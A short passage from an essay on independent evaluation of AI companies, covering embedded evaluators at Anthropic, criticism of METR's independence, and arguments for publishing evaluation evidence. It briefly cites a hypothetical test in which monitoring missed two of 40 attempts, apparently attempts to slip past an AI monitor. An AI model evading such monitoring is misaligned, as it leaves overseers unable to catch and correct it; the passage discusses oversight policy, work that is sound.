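In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic if it were held to the legal independence standards for accountants. This is a fair criticism of METR as a regulator, but it does less to undermine METR as a source of evidence, provided METR can publish what it finds.

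Cotra wants evaluators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions, so that readers can form their own views. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists with nothing to gain from faster progress could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly. Cotra admits this has limits. The METR team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

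Companies have a serious reason to withhold details that would help competitors move faster, since a faster race might increase the risk everyone is trying to measure. But they could share some useful evidence without helping a rival build a more powerful model. At the imaginary company with two teams, an outsider could learn a great deal from knowing that monitoring missed two of 40 attempts and reading a short description of how staff ran the test.
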